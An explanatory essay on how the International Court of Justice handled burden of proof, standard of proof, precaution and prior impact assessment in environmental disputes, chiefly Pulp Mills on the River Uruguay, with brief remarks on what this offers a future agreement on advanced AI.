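# Precaution, burden of proof and prior risk assessment in environmental cases at the International Court of Justice, and what they offer an AI agreement

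## What do burden of proof, precaution and prevention mean in a dispute between states?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the main court of the United Nations, hears legal disputes between states. Some of these disputes concern environmental harm that crosses a border. For example, one state may license a mill or a road that its neighbour fears will harm a river they share, and the judges may have to decide before the science is settled. The state that licensed the project also holds much of the evidence. Two ideas in international law bear on this imbalance. One is precaution, the idea that scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is no reason to postpone measures against it. The other is a duty to study a project's likely effects before it starts. A leading judgment on both is the ICJ's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), in which Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills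 on the river between them. An international agreement on advanced AI would face the same imbalance, since the companies and governments that build the systems would hold most of the evidence about their dangers.

The Court has fifteen judges. Only states can appear before it, as the ICJ explains in its short public guide, so neither the fishermen downstream of a mill nor the company that runs it can be a party. The states must also have consented. Two states may sign a special agreement that hands the Court an existing dispute. A treaty may contain a clause that sends later disputes about it to the Court, and more than 300 treaties do. A state may also file a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction towards any other state that has filed one. Argentina relied on a clause in the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, the treaty under which the two countries manage the river.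 The ICJ's *Handbook* (2019) counts 47 cases since 1946 in which states had raised formal preliminary objections to the Court's jurisdiction or to the admissibility of a claim, and about two-thirds had succeeded.

The Court cannot open a case itself, and it has no investigators. It relies mainly on documents that the parties attach to their written pleadings, and then holds two or three weeks of hearings. It can also call for documents, appoint experts, inspect a site and summon witnesses, but it seldom does. Up to the end of 2018 it had never summoned a witness itself, and it lists only two site inspections, one of them by its predecessor before the Second World War. A fact that neither party documents will therefore usually stay unknown, and the rules of evidence determine which party is disadvantaged as a result.

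### Who must prove, how convincingly, and what silence adds

Suppose a factory opens on a river in state A. Two years later, thousands of fish die downstream in state B. Nobody measured the water before the factory opened, so there is nothing to compare the present river with. B sues A, claiming that the factory's waste killed the fish.

The burden of proof determines which party loses on a fact when the evidence does not settle it. Before the Court, the party that asserts a fact must prove it. Suppose B's biologist says the waste killed the fish, A's biologist blames a hot summer, and the judges find the two equally credible. B loses because it asserted that the waste was the cause. If the burden were reversed, A would have to prove that the waste did not kill the fish, and would lose on the same evidence. The burden matters only when the judges remain undecided. The ICJ's *Pulp Mills* judgment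 applies the same rule to facts asserted by the applicant and by the respondent, so if A claims that a pesticide spill at a farm in B killed the fish, A must prove the spill.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before the Court treats a fact as established. Neither the Court's founding Statute nor its Rules set one. Suppose the judges think it about two-thirds likely that the waste killed the fish. B wins if it need only show that its account is more probable than not, but loses if it must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, as a criminal prosecutor must in many countries. The burden of proof is on B in both cases. *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) lists *prima facie* proof alongside the test of probability. Under the *prima facie* standard, evidence counts as conclusive if the other side does not rebut it, so the evidence of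 B's biologist might be enough if A filed no answer.

A state's silence can also count against it through an adverse inference, a conclusion of fact that a court draws against a party because it did not produce evidence it could be expected to hold. Suppose A's inspectors log everything the factory discharges, but A does not file the logs. The judges may infer that the logs would have hurt A's case, and in a close dispute that may be enough for B to win. B still carries the burden and must meet the same standard of proof, but it has one more piece of evidence, which A can rebut by producing the logs. The Court came near to this reasoning as early as *Corfu Channel* (1949), where it gave a claimant more room to rely on indirect evidence because the other state controlled the territory where the proof lay.

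If A never kept logs, however, it is not withholding anything, and the lack of logs may mean only that nobody looked. Whether this should count against A depends on whether A had a duty to look, which is a question about A's obligations rather than about evidence.

A respondent that refuses to appear does not lose by default. The Court must still satisfy itself that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. The ICJ's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2026), the judgment in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, gives the burden and the standard of proof one paragraph each, under separate headings. It addresses Myanmar's non-co-operation some fifty paragraphs later, in a subsection of "evidential weight". This placement fits the idea that a party's silence affects how much the other side's evidence is worth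 but does not shift the burden of proof. The case was a major one, since the Court had never before condemned a state for genocide, as AFP (2026) reported in *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya*.

### Prevention and precaution

A's obligations to B are separate from the rules of evidence. The oldest is the duty of prevention, which requires a state to use the means at its disposal to avoid significant harm to other states from activities under its jurisdiction. This is customary law, which binds states through their general practice even where they have signed no treaty on the subject. Principle 2 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) expresses the same idea and extends it to areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas. Because the harm must be significant, a trace of factory waste that B's laboratory can just detect does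 not trigger the duty, but a fish kill large enough to matter to B probably does.

According to de Sadeleer's *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, prevention applies to risks that experts can identify and calculate, and precaution to risks that they can only suspect. If A's factory discharges mercury, whose effect on fish is well known, A has a duty of prevention. If it discharges a new bleaching compound that a few laboratory studies, but not others, have linked to deformed larvae, the case calls for precaution. The distinction is often less clear in practice. De Sadeleer asks whether a preventive measure presupposes complete knowledge of the risk, and because few real risks are completely understood, most projects fall somewhere between these two examples.

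The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which is not a binding treaty. It provides that when an activity threatens "serious or irreversible damage", states should not treat scientific uncertainty as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Someone must still point to a threat of damage that grave. States apply the approach "according to their capabilities", so a rich state owes more than a poor one. Some treaties require less. De Sadeleer notes that the 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic requires only "reasonable grounds for concern", and the feared damage need not be serious or irreversible.

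Some governments, including that of the United States, have preferred the term precautionary "approach", which sounds less binding, while the institutions of the European Union have preferred "principle". De Sadeleer dismisses the disagreement as a semantic squabble. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois (2019), in *The Role of International Law in the Promotion of the Precautionary Principle*, think that states usually choose the word deliberately, but that the difference is mostly symbolic in practice.

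The more serious problem is that lawyers use "precaution" for at least three legal effects, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

Precaution can mean permission to act before the science is settled. Suppose that A, worried by the larvae studies, suspends the factory's licence or bans imports of the bleaching compound, and the state that exports the compound complains that A has no proof of danger. A can then cite precaution in its defence. Many trade disputes follow this pattern, and critics object that such a defence lets governments disguise protectionism as caution.

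Precaution can mean a duty to act. Under that duty, if A has seen the studies and done nothing, and B complains, A cannot reply that the studies were inconclusive. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois report that courts of the European Union have read precaution this way, holding that it "requires" public authorities to take appropriate measures against potential risks to health, safety and the environment.

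Precaution can also mean a shift in the burden of proof, so that A loses unless it shows that the compound is harmless. Ambrus (2012), in *The Precautionary Principle and a Fair Allocation of the Burden of Proof*, distinguishes two settings in which people claim such a shift. One is the decision whether to allow an activity, where the party proposing it would have to show that it will do no harm. The other is a dispute before a court. States, including Argentina in *Pulp Mills*, had asked international courts and similar bodies for the shift, but none had succeeded when Ambrus wrote. The burden matters because evidence about risk is difficult and expensive to collect, and the party that must collect it may lose for that reason alone.

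The wording of Principle 15 supports the first two readings much better than the third. It removes an excuse for delay, but it doesn't address what a court should do when it cannot tell whether a past event caused harm. Mistakes also have different consequences in licensing and in court. A regulator who refuses a licence until the applicant has shown that a factory is safe imposes a delay, which the applicant can end by doing the studies. A court that reverses the burden may hold a state responsible for dead fish when nobody has established what killed them. It is therefore consistent to favour shifting the burden in licensing and oppose it in court.

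### Effort, assessment and two kinds of duty

The duty of prevention requires A to exercise due diligence, which means making an appropriate effort to protect B's fish, not guaranteeing that they come to no harm. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ described that effort under the River Uruguay treaty. A state must adopt suitable rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", and supervise private operators as well as public ones. If A set limits on the factory's waste, inspected the factory and fined it for breaches, A may have met its duty even if a valve then failed one night and the fish died. A would not have shown the required vigilance if it had set the same limits but never sent an inspector.

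De Sadeleer criticizes this standard because customary law does not specify what diligent conduct consists of. The criticism is fair, and this gap makes a failure of diligence hard to define in general terms. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois are more hopeful. They argue that reversing the burden of proof has become less necessary as states' positive duties have grown, because these duties change what the claimant has to prove. Instead of proving the risk itself, B can show that A had no laws or procedures for identifying, measuring and guarding against it. They see no particular difficulty in proving such a failure, which seems right if A had no procedure at all. But if A had one and ran it badly, B must still argue about how much effort was enough.

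The most definite of these positive duties is to carry out an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a full study of a project's likely effects, before the project starts. Under Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration, the EIA is "a national instrument", a tool of domestic administration, which states are to use for proposed activities that are likely to have a significant adverse impact and that need a national authority's decision. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ went further and held that general international law now requires an EIA where a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. It added that a state has not exercised due diligence if it plans works liable to affect the river and skips the study. The duty depends on such a risk, so a state first needs a way to find out whether one exists. Lawyers call this first check a preliminary assessment.

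An EIA would probably have changed the case of the dead fish, because a competent study of a riverside factory normally records the state of the water beforehand. B lacks those measurements. If A never made the study, its omission helped create the uncertainty that now makes B's claim fail. B can object to that omission, but only as a procedural failure.

International lawyers divide a state's duties into substantive and procedural obligations. Substantive obligations concern the harm itself, such as a duty not to pollute the river or to take proper care to prevent pollution. Procedural obligations are duties to assess, notify and consult. Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration covers notification and consultation, and asks that notice be "prior and timely" and that consultation begin early and in good faith. In *Pulp Mills* the ICJ observed that substantive obligations tend to be broad, while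 procedural ones are narrower and more specific. This makes a procedural breach easier to prove, since dates and letters can show whether A notified B before it licensed the factory, without testimony from a biologist.

Argentina argued that procedural and substantive obligations were indivisible, so that a breach of procedure was automatically a breach of substance. Uruguay called the argument artificial. The Court accepted that the two have a "functional link", since consultation helps to prevent harm, but held that a state must answer for each separately. It found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations to co-operate but not its substantive obligations to protect the environment.

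The EIA doesn't fit neatly into the division between procedural and substantive obligations. The judgment treats it as procedural, because Uruguay had to send it to Argentina before deciding on the mills, and also as substantive, because it is part of protecting the river. Maljean-Dubois and Richard, in *The International Court of Justice’s Judgement of 20 April 2010*, reject the distinction as artificial, partly because of its effect on remedies. Because the Court found only procedural breaches, it awarded Argentina nothing beyond satisfaction, a remedy for non-material injury that often consists of the Court's declaration that a breach occurred. B could likewise obtain a judgment that A should have studied the river but receive no compensation for the fish.

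## Why did the Court refuse to reverse the burden of proof in Pulp Mills?

Before Argentina, New Zealand and Ireland had also asked an international court to make the other side prove that its project was safe, New Zealand against France in 1995 and Ireland against the United Kingdom in 2001. Between those two cases, Hungary asked the ICJ to excuse it from a treaty because nobody knew enough about the ecological risks. None of the three states obtained a ruling that precaution shifts the burden of proof, but they failed for different reasons, not all of which counted against Argentina.

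### New Zealand, Hungary and Ireland

In June 1995 France announced a last series of eight nuclear tests in the South Pacific, under the atolls of Mururoa and Fangataufa. New Zealand feared that the explosions would fracture the atolls and let radioactive material leak into the sea. It could not file a new case, because France had withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction, so it tried to reopen the case it had brought against France over nuclear testing in 1973. The Court had closed that case in 1974, after France undertook to stop testing in the atmosphere, but had said that New Zealand could return if the basis of the judgment were affected.

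According to Palmer (1995), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Sir Geoffrey Palmer*, New Zealand wanted the precautionary principle to require France to assess the tests before carrying them out and to demonstrate that they posed no real risk. The states that might suffer the harm would not have to demonstrate that the risk was real.

The Court never considered this argument. According to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), a summary of the order, the judges held by twelve votes to three that the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests. Only a return to atmospheric testing could therefore affect the judgment's basis, and the new tests were underground. The order is not authority for or against reversing the burden of proof. Only the dissents discuss the issue, and they are not binding.

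*Dissenting opinion by Judge Weeramantry* (Weeramantry, 1995) makes the fullest argument for reversal. Weeramantry wrote that when one state complains that another is about to cause irreversible damage, the other state may hold most of the necessary information. He argued that environmental law cannot function without a principle that addresses this problem, and he thought precaution was that principle. The facts of the case supported his argument. By New Zealand's account, France had allowed three limited scientific investigations at Mururoa and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions had taken place. Jacques Cousteau, who led one of the three, concluded that radioactive material could leak out within 100 to 300 years. France answered that its nuclear tests were safe and that New Zealand was imagining disasters on a Hollywood scale.

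Weeramantry wrote that the Court could either require New Zealand to make out a *prima facie* case of danger or treat the danger as established unless France proved the tests safe. He called the second approach "sufficiently well established in international law for the Court to act upon it". He then applied the first, which he thought sufficient, so his endorsement of reversal did not affect even his own conclusion.

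His support for "well established" is weak. The general statements of precaution that he quotes, including Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, do not mention the burden of proof. Two of his texts do place the burden of showing that an activity is safe on the state that wants to carry it out. Under the 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic, France and the United Kingdom had to report studies showing no hazard if they wished to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste at sea. Agenda 21, the action plan that governments adopted at Rio, said states should not store such waste near the sea unless the science showed no unacceptable risk. But both texts concern radioactive waste, and Agenda 21 isn't binding. The convention places the burden on these states because its parties agreed to that, so it is good evidence that states can reverse the burden by treaty, but much weaker evidence that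 general international law had already reversed it.

Palmer, a former prime minister of New Zealand, sat as its judge ad hoc, a judge whom a state may choose for a single case when none of its nationals is on the bench. He proposed weighing four elements: the size of the risk, its probability, the usefulness of the tests and the cost of averting the danger. He thought France could avert the danger at little cost by producing a study that outsiders could verify, and that a few more tests could be of little use after so many. He considered this enough for a *prima facie* case. He was more cautious about the law than Weeramantry, writing only that precaution "may now be" a principle of customary law. He also declined to apply New Zealand's argument about the burden of proof because France had not yet had to answer it.

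Hungary's dispute differed because Hungary wanted to stop its own construction work, not a neighbour's. In 1977 it had agreed with Czechoslovakia to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. The power plant at Gabčíkovo would release water through its turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked, and a second dam downstream at Nagymaros would even out the surges. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October. Among other things, it feared for the riverbank wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

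In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice decided whether Hungary had been entitled to do this. The Court quotes a June 1989 letter in which Hungary's deputy prime minister passed on the view of a committee of scientists: "we do not have adequate knowledge of the consequences of environmental risks". The committee considered the risk unacceptable but conceded that nobody could be certain the harm would follow, and it recommended further study.

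Before the Court, Hungary called this situation a "state of ecological necessity". Necessity is a defence in customary law that excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state that pleads it must prove it. The Court accepted that the natural environment could be an essential interest, but held that serious uncertainty about the dams' effects could not alone establish a peril. It also thought Hungary had other ways to protect Budapest's water supply, such as treating the river water. The Court rejected Hungary's plea, although it also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully when it unilaterally diverted the Danube in 1992.

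Hungary invoked precaution to justify acting before the science was settled. The Court's rejection of that argument does not decide who must prove what when a neighbour sues to stop a project, but it does show how little weight the Court gave to uncertainty in 1997. Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, explains this by the fact that the precautionary principle was still forming, and says the result could have been different had states adopted it by then. Nagy was counsel for Hungary and acknowledges not writing as an impartial observer. The explanation is plausible for the Danube case, but it cannot account for *Pulp Mills*, which the Court decided thirteen years later, when many more treaties contained the principle.

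The 1997 judgment did mention precaution, noting that "both Parties agree" on the need to take the required precautionary measures. As Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois point out, the European Court of Human Rights quoted this passage in a 2009 case against Romania but left out the words about the parties. This made it look as if the ICJ itself had recognized the need, when it had recorded an agreement between two litigants.

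Ireland made the most direct attempt to reverse the burden of proof. The United Kingdom was about to start a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make mixed oxide fuel, or MOX, from plutonium and uranium. Ireland began an arbitration under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea and asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a separate court, to keep the plant closed until the arbitrators could take over. Ireland argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that the plant's discharges would do no harm. The United Kingdom replied that Ireland had produced no proof of serious harm and that the principle did not apply on these facts.

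In December 2001 the Hamburg tribunal declined to stop the plant, because it saw no urgent need to do so in the short time before the arbitrators could act. It did not rule on the burden of proof, but it held that prudence and caution required the two governments to exchange information about the plant's risks, and it ordered them to consult. This gave Ireland part of what it needed, since an order to share information helps a state that lacks evidence. The arbitrators never decided the merits, because Ireland withdrew its claim after the European Union's Court of Justice held in 2006 that the dispute belonged within the Union's legal system.

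Thus, when Argentina brought its case against Uruguay in 2006, it had no precedent for reversing the burden of proof, although no ruling had clearly excluded doing so.

### The mills at Fray Bentos

The 1975 Statute gives Argentina and Uruguay the right to use the river's water for domestic, farming and industrial purposes and obliges both to prevent pollution. It set up a joint commission, known by its Spanish initials as CARU. A state that plans works liable to affect the river must inform the other through CARU, and if the other objects, the two have 180 days to negotiate.

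The case concerned two eucalyptus pulp mills near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos, across the river from the Argentine region of Gualeguaychú. The Spanish company ENCE planned the first and applied to Uruguay's environmental authorities in July 2002. CARU asked for the company's environmental study and then for further information. Uruguay issued the first environmental permit in October 2003, while CARU was still waiting for that information. The two presidents met the same day. Argentina maintains that Uruguay's president promised to issue no permit until Uruguay had dealt with Argentina's concerns, and Uruguay denies it. CARU then stopped work for more than six months because the two sides could not agree on how to consult. ENCE gave up the site in September 2006 and never built there.

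The Finnish company Botnia did build its mill, called Orion, which received an initial permit in February 2005. A high-level group of officials met twelve times between August 2005 and January 2006 without reaching agreement, while Uruguay continued to issue permits for the port, the chimney and the foundations. Argentina sued on 4 May 2006 and asked the Court to order a halt to construction, which the Court refused in July. Mediation by the King of Spain also failed. The mill started up on 9 November 2007, one day after Uruguay authorized it.

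When the Court gave judgment in April 2010, the mill had been running for nearly two and a half years. New Zealand and Ireland had argued about harm that might happen in the future. Argentina had begun the same way, but by the end the parties could also argue about measurements from a working mill. Both had filed what the Court called a vast amount of scientific material. Consultants to the International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank that had helped to pay for the mill, had produced further reports. Precaution is most useful when nobody can yet observe an activity's effects, and here the parties had begun to observe them.

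### From paragraph 160 to paragraph 164

The Court dealt with the burden of proof in five paragraphs, before it turned to the evidence on pollution.

Argentina made two arguments (paragraph 160). The first was that the 1975 Statute takes a precautionary approach, so Uruguay had to establish that the Orion mill would not cause significant damage to the environment. The second was that the Statute places the burden of proof equally on both states, so Uruguay had to persuade the Court that the mill was harmless and Argentina had to persuade it that the mill was harmful.

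The second argument, that each state bears an equal onus to persuade the Court of its own account, does not work as a rule about the burden of proof because it does not determine who loses if neither succeeds. It makes better sense as a demand that both states provide evidence, and the Court accepted something similar a few paragraphs later.

Uruguay replied (paragraph 161) that the Court's settled case law put the burden on Argentina as the applicant. It argued that precaution could reverse the burden only if a treaty explicitly provided for this, and that the 1975 Statute did not. It added that a reversal would make no difference, because Argentina's case was so weak and the independent evidence so extensive.

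In paragraph 162 the Court restated the ordinary rule, *onus probandi incumbit actori*, under which whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Uruguay's version differed slightly, placing the burden on Argentina because it was the applicant.

The Court qualified this in paragraph 163. The applicant should submit its evidence first, but the respondent should still co-operate by providing any evidence it has that could help the Court resolve the dispute. This was the Court's only answer to the problem that had troubled Weeramantry. The duty is modest, because the Court attached no penalty to it here and it does not determine who loses if the evidence produced is inconclusive.

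In paragraph 164, the Court accepted that a precautionary approach "may be relevant" to interpreting and applying the Statute, but held that "it does not follow" that precaution reverses the burden of proof. It also rejected the argument that the burden fell equally on both parties, because nothing in the Statute indicated this.

### A conclusion with little argument

The Court did not explain why a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. It did not discuss Principle 15 or the earlier dissents. It cited four of its own judgments for the ordinary rule, on a maritime boundary in the Black Sea, sovereignty over some small islands near Singapore, genocide in Bosnia and military activities in Nicaragua. These judgments show that the rule is well established, but none addressed how it applies when environmental harm is scientifically uncertain, which was Argentina's ground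 for seeking an exception.

The Court could have given better reasons for its refusal. One is that some versions of precaution reverse the burden of proof and others do not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets Principle 15 beside the Wingspread statement of 1998, in which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity "rather than the public". Principle 15, which governments negotiated, does not mention the burden of proof. A person can therefore consistently accept the version that states endorsed and reject the reversal. The Court was logically correct that the reversal "does not follow" from precaution, though it did not explain why.

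Another reason comes from the 1975 Statute, which the Court read elsewhere in the judgment as balancing each state's right to use the river for economic purposes against its obligation to protect it. A rule that resolved every doubt against the state using the river would upset that balance. If the two governments had wanted such an important rule, one would expect them to have written it into the treaty.

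The ruling is also limited to one treaty. The Court found no reversal of the burden of proof in it, but did not hold that a treaty could never reverse the burden. Uruguay had assumed that an explicit clause could do so. The Court neither adopted nor rejected Uruguay's further claim that the clause must be explicit, so a party could still argue that a treaty's structure or purpose reverses the burden. After this judgment, however, a careful negotiator would state the reversal expressly, as some treaties do by placing the burden on the party that wants to act.

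It is less clear what effect precaution has if it may only guide interpretation. Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois note that the Court did not specify any concrete consequences. They ask whether precaution would then be merely an "interstitial norm", the lawyer Vaughan Lowe's term for a principle that helps judges fit other rules together but does not itself regulate how states behave. The judgment is at least open to that reading. The two governments had agreed that precaution should inform the reading of the Statute, so the Court did not have to decide whether precaution was binding as customary law, and it did not.

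### The critics

The longest criticism from inside the Court came from Cançado Trindade (2010), a judge who had voted with the majority. In *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade*, he regrets the Court's "unfortunate overlooking of the general principles of law". He complains that it examined chemical discharges with diligence and zeal but mentioned legal principles only in passing, although both parties had invoked them. He devotes some forty paragraphs to the precautionary principle, which the Court addressed only in paragraph 164.

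Cançado Trindade argues from the Court's founding Statute, which lists general principles of law separately from treaties and custom. He infers that a principle can bind states without first becoming custom, and that lawyers who ask whether precaution has reached customary status have misunderstood what a principle is. If he is right, precaution was already law in 2010. But that would not have been enough for Argentina, because a binding principle need not include a rule about the burden of proof. Cançado Trindade also accepted that the Court's findings were those it could reach on a strict valuation of the evidence.

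Judge ad hoc Raúl Vinuesa, whom Argentina had chosen, argued more briefly for a similar view of the law. He was the only judge to dissent in July 2006, when the Court declined to halt construction, and he wrote then that the precautionary principle was already a rule of general international law. In 2010 he was one of three judges who voted against the finding that Uruguay had met its substantive obligations. His position is open to the same reply as Cançado Trindade's, that the legal status of precaution is a separate question from its effect on proof. The critics on the bench offered much more on its legal status.

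In *Science and the Precautionary Principle in International Courts and Tribunals* (2011), Caroline Foster argues that rules about the burden of proof are hard to classify as purely procedural, because other values, such as procedural fairness and the protection of health and the environment, may sometimes override the search for the correct facts. This is a fair objection to the Court's approach. The Court treated the burden as a technical matter to settle before its main analysis, but deciding which party loses when the facts are uncertain is a substantive choice.

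Ambrus likewise treats the question as one of fair allocation, and asks whether there are good reasons for shifting the burden. One possible reason is that the builder usually earns the profit and holds the data, so it should bear the burden of proof. That reason was strong against France, which controlled access to the atolls. It was weaker against Uruguay, because the river is shared, Argentina could take samples on its own side, and it came to court with experts in hydrology, chemistry and atmospheric science. A judge could have accepted Weeramantry's argument in full and still found that the difficulty he described was much smaller at Fray Bentos.

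A different argument for reversal concerns incentives. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends shifting the burden of proof on safety because doing so makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of what they do. Sachs is writing about regulation, but the argument also applies to states. If a court resolves doubt in favour of the state building a project, that state gains little in court from studies that might reveal harm. The duty to assess such a project in advance partly addresses this concern, but it does not determine who loses if the study is inconclusive.

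### What can be said for the Court

The difficulty with fully reversing the burden of proof is the number of separate harms a claimant can allege. Argentina complained about oxygen levels, phosphorus, algal blooms, phenols, dioxins, air pollution and malformed microscopic animals. Uruguay would have had to disprove each of these, and Argentina could easily have added more. The usual defence of the ordinary rule, that nobody can prove a negative, is too strong, because Uruguay would only have had to prove that the mill would cause no significant damage, and companies regularly offer regulators evidence of that sort.

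A milder version of reversal avoids most of this problem. Elsewhere in his dissent, Weeramantry wrote that the burden shifts once somebody has shown a danger *prima facie*, or within the bounds of reasonable possibility. The claimant would then have to produce some evidence for each alleged harm before the builder had to answer it. This seems to be the best version of the argument for reversal, and the Court does not address it in paragraph 164. It might not have helped Argentina much, because the Court found no evidence of a breach on several of its complaints, so the burden would not have shifted. On others, including air pollution, the Court found the evidence "insufficient", and the milder rule could conceivably have changed the result.

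The defence of the refusal that best fits the judgment is that reversing the burden would have given Argentina some of the power the Court had just denied it, to delay a project by objecting to it. Argentina had argued that once it objected, Uruguay could not build until the Court ruled. Uruguay said this would give its neighbour a veto over its projects, and Argentina replied that the judges, not either state, would make the final decision. The Court sided with Uruguay. It held that the Statute did not give it the role of authorizing projects, and that after the negotiation period a state may go ahead "at its own risk". With the burden reversed, Argentina could have objected, sued and waited for Uruguay to prove the mill harmless, and every gap in the science would have counted against the mill.

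An advocate of reversal can reply that the words "at its own risk" favour Argentina. If Uruguay chose to build while Argentina objected and the science was unsettled, perhaps Uruguay should bear the risk that the science stays unsettled. The Court seems to have meant only that a state which builds early may have to answer for what it has built if the Court later finds a breach. The reply still has force, and the Court did not answer it in the judgment.

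The word "veto" also overstates the danger, because a burden of proof can be easy or hard to meet. If Uruguay had needed to show only that significant harm was less likely than not, a competent study might have been enough, and Argentina would have had nothing like a veto. If Uruguay had needed to exclude every reasonable doubt, few large factories on a shared river could have met the test. The effect of a reversal on Uruguay therefore depends on the standard of proof, which the Court did not specify in these five paragraphs.

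## How much proof did the Court demand, and how did it judge the science?

The International Court of Justice never named a standard of proof in Argentina's case against Uruguay, *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), so readers have to infer it from what the judges accepted and rejected. In most of the judgment's paragraphs on pollution, Argentina reports a problem in the river, Uruguay denies that the mill caused it or suggests another source, and the Court finds the link unproved.

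The parties had plenty of data. Scientists from two Argentine universities sampled ten sites between November 2007, when the Orion mill started up, and April 2009. Uruguay's environmental agency had been sampling the river at sixteen sites since March 2006, and the Uruguayan water utility and Botnia took their own measurements. Argentina complained that Uruguay had much greater, if not exclusive, access to the facts. The Court disagreed, because Argentina had produced a lot of evidence itself and could read Uruguay's.

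The judges also said that they would mainly weigh the data rather than the parties' conflicting interpretations. But the two sides disagreed mostly about causes, which cannot be established from measurements alone.

### Phosphorus, nonylphenols and one fish

Phosphorus feeds algae, and both governments accepted that the river contained a lot of it. Uruguay put the total from all sources at about 19,000 tonnes a year and the mill's share in 2008 at 15 tonnes, less than 0.1 per cent. Argentina did not dispute these figures. The mill's waste water averaged 0.59 milligrams of phosphorus per litre that year, far below Uruguay's limit of 5. Phosphorus in the river exceeded Uruguay's much stricter limit for water that people drink or bathe in. The Court did not count this as a breach, because phosphorus had been high before the mill opened and Uruguay was offsetting the mill's contribution, partly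 through a plan to treat the sewage of Fray Bentos.

On 4 February 2009 blue-green algae bloomed in the river. Argentina blamed the mill, citing satellite images of chlorophyll and traces of effluent in the algae. Uruguay replied that the bloom could have started far upstream, and that the most likely cause was sewage from the crowds at the annual carnival in Gualeguaychú, on the Argentine side. Both sides agreed that algae need warmth, slow or reversed flow and plenty of nutrients. The Court held that Argentina had not established "to the satisfaction of the Court" that the mill's nutrients caused the bloom. It did not find that the carnival was responsible, and did not need to, since Uruguay only had to leave the cause in doubt.

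The mill's tiny share of the yearly total is weaker evidence than it looks, because blooms are local. On a hot day, with the water barely moving, the mill could have supplied a much larger share of the nutrients near Fray Bentos. Uruguay's own agency had warned in 2005 that blooms were becoming more frequent and intense. It compared the nitrogen and phosphorus it expected from the mill to the amounts in the untreated sewage of a city of 65,000 people. The Court quoted this warning in its judgment but did not estimate the local share.

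Argentina's evidence was better on nonylphenols, pollutants that it traced to industrial detergents. Of its 46 measurements from water samples, the highest came from just off the mill and from the algal bloom, with lower levels upstream and further downstream. Concentrations in the riverbed rose quickly between September 2006 and February 2009, the period in which the mill opened. In the same area, Argentina's scientists found rotifers (microscopic animals) without their spines, clams that had lost fat, and fish with signs of hormonal disruption. Uruguay answered that the mill had never used these detergents, and it filed sworn statements from Botnia officials.

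The Court found no "clear evidence" of a link between the mill and the nonylphenols in the river. It noted that Argentina had raised the issue only in a report of June 2009, although Argentina had been testing since November 2008. This is the Court's least satisfying finding. Concentrations that peak beside a factory are evidence, though circumstantial, that the factory is the source, and the company's officials had an obvious interest in denying the charge. The Court recorded their denial without saying how much weight it deserved. The judgment also mentions no direct test of the mill's waste water for these chemicals, which would have been more useful than either side's evidence.

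The claim about dioxins and furans, two related groups of toxic compounds, was much weaker. Argentina accepted that their concentration in the riverbed was generally very low, but said it was rising. It also cited a sample of sábalo, a river fish, in which one specimen had elevated levels. Uruguay replied that sábalo migrate over long distances, that many other industries operate along the river, and that levels in the mill's effluent were not measurably higher than the river's earlier levels. The Court again found no "clear evidence" of a link, though one migratory fish could hardly have shown where the dioxins came from under any standard of proof.

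Argentina also hurt its own case by claiming for the first time at the hearings that dissolved oxygen had fallen to 3.8 milligrams per litre, below the agreed minimum of 5.6. Uruguay replied that Argentina had misread a Spanish term, *oxidabilidad*, which refers to the demand for oxygen, not the amount in the water. The Court agreed and noted that Argentina's own report had described the river's oxygen as normal.

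### Limits that the two states had already agreed

Argentina would have needed less of this evidence if it could have shown that the mill broke a numerical limit. The 1975 Statute vaguely defines pollution as the introduction of substances with "harmful effects", but the river commission, CARU, had made the definition more specific by adopting water quality standards. Each country has one vote on CARU, so both had agreed to these standards.

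The Court relied on CARU's standards when Argentina argued that Fray Bentos was a bad place for a mill. The water there sometimes stagnates or runs backwards, so waste may linger. Argentina had modelled the flow in three dimensions, using about a year of sonar readings, whereas Botnia's assessment had used a two-dimensional model. The Court saw "no need" to examine in detail which kind of model was scientifically sound. It reasoned in paragraph 214 that CARU "must have taken into account" the river's capacity to absorb waste, including near Fray Bentos, when it set its standards. The Court could not find a breach unless Argentina established that the mill's discharges exceeded those standards.

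The Court therefore relied heavily on the agreed limits to decide whether Argentina had proved its claims. Judges are badly placed to decide how much waste a stretch of river can take, but they can check whether a measured concentration is above or below a limit. Such limits can also help a claimant. The Court said that an oxygen level of 3.8 would, if proven, have violated CARU's standards, so Argentina would not have had to prove that any fish had died.

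But "must have taken into account" is an assumption about what CARU considered, not a finding. CARU adopted the relevant part of its standards in 1990, more than a decade before anyone applied to build a mill at Fray Bentos. The Court could assume this more easily because neither side had argued that the standards overlooked local conditions. It added that the two states should review the standards if they proved inadequate.

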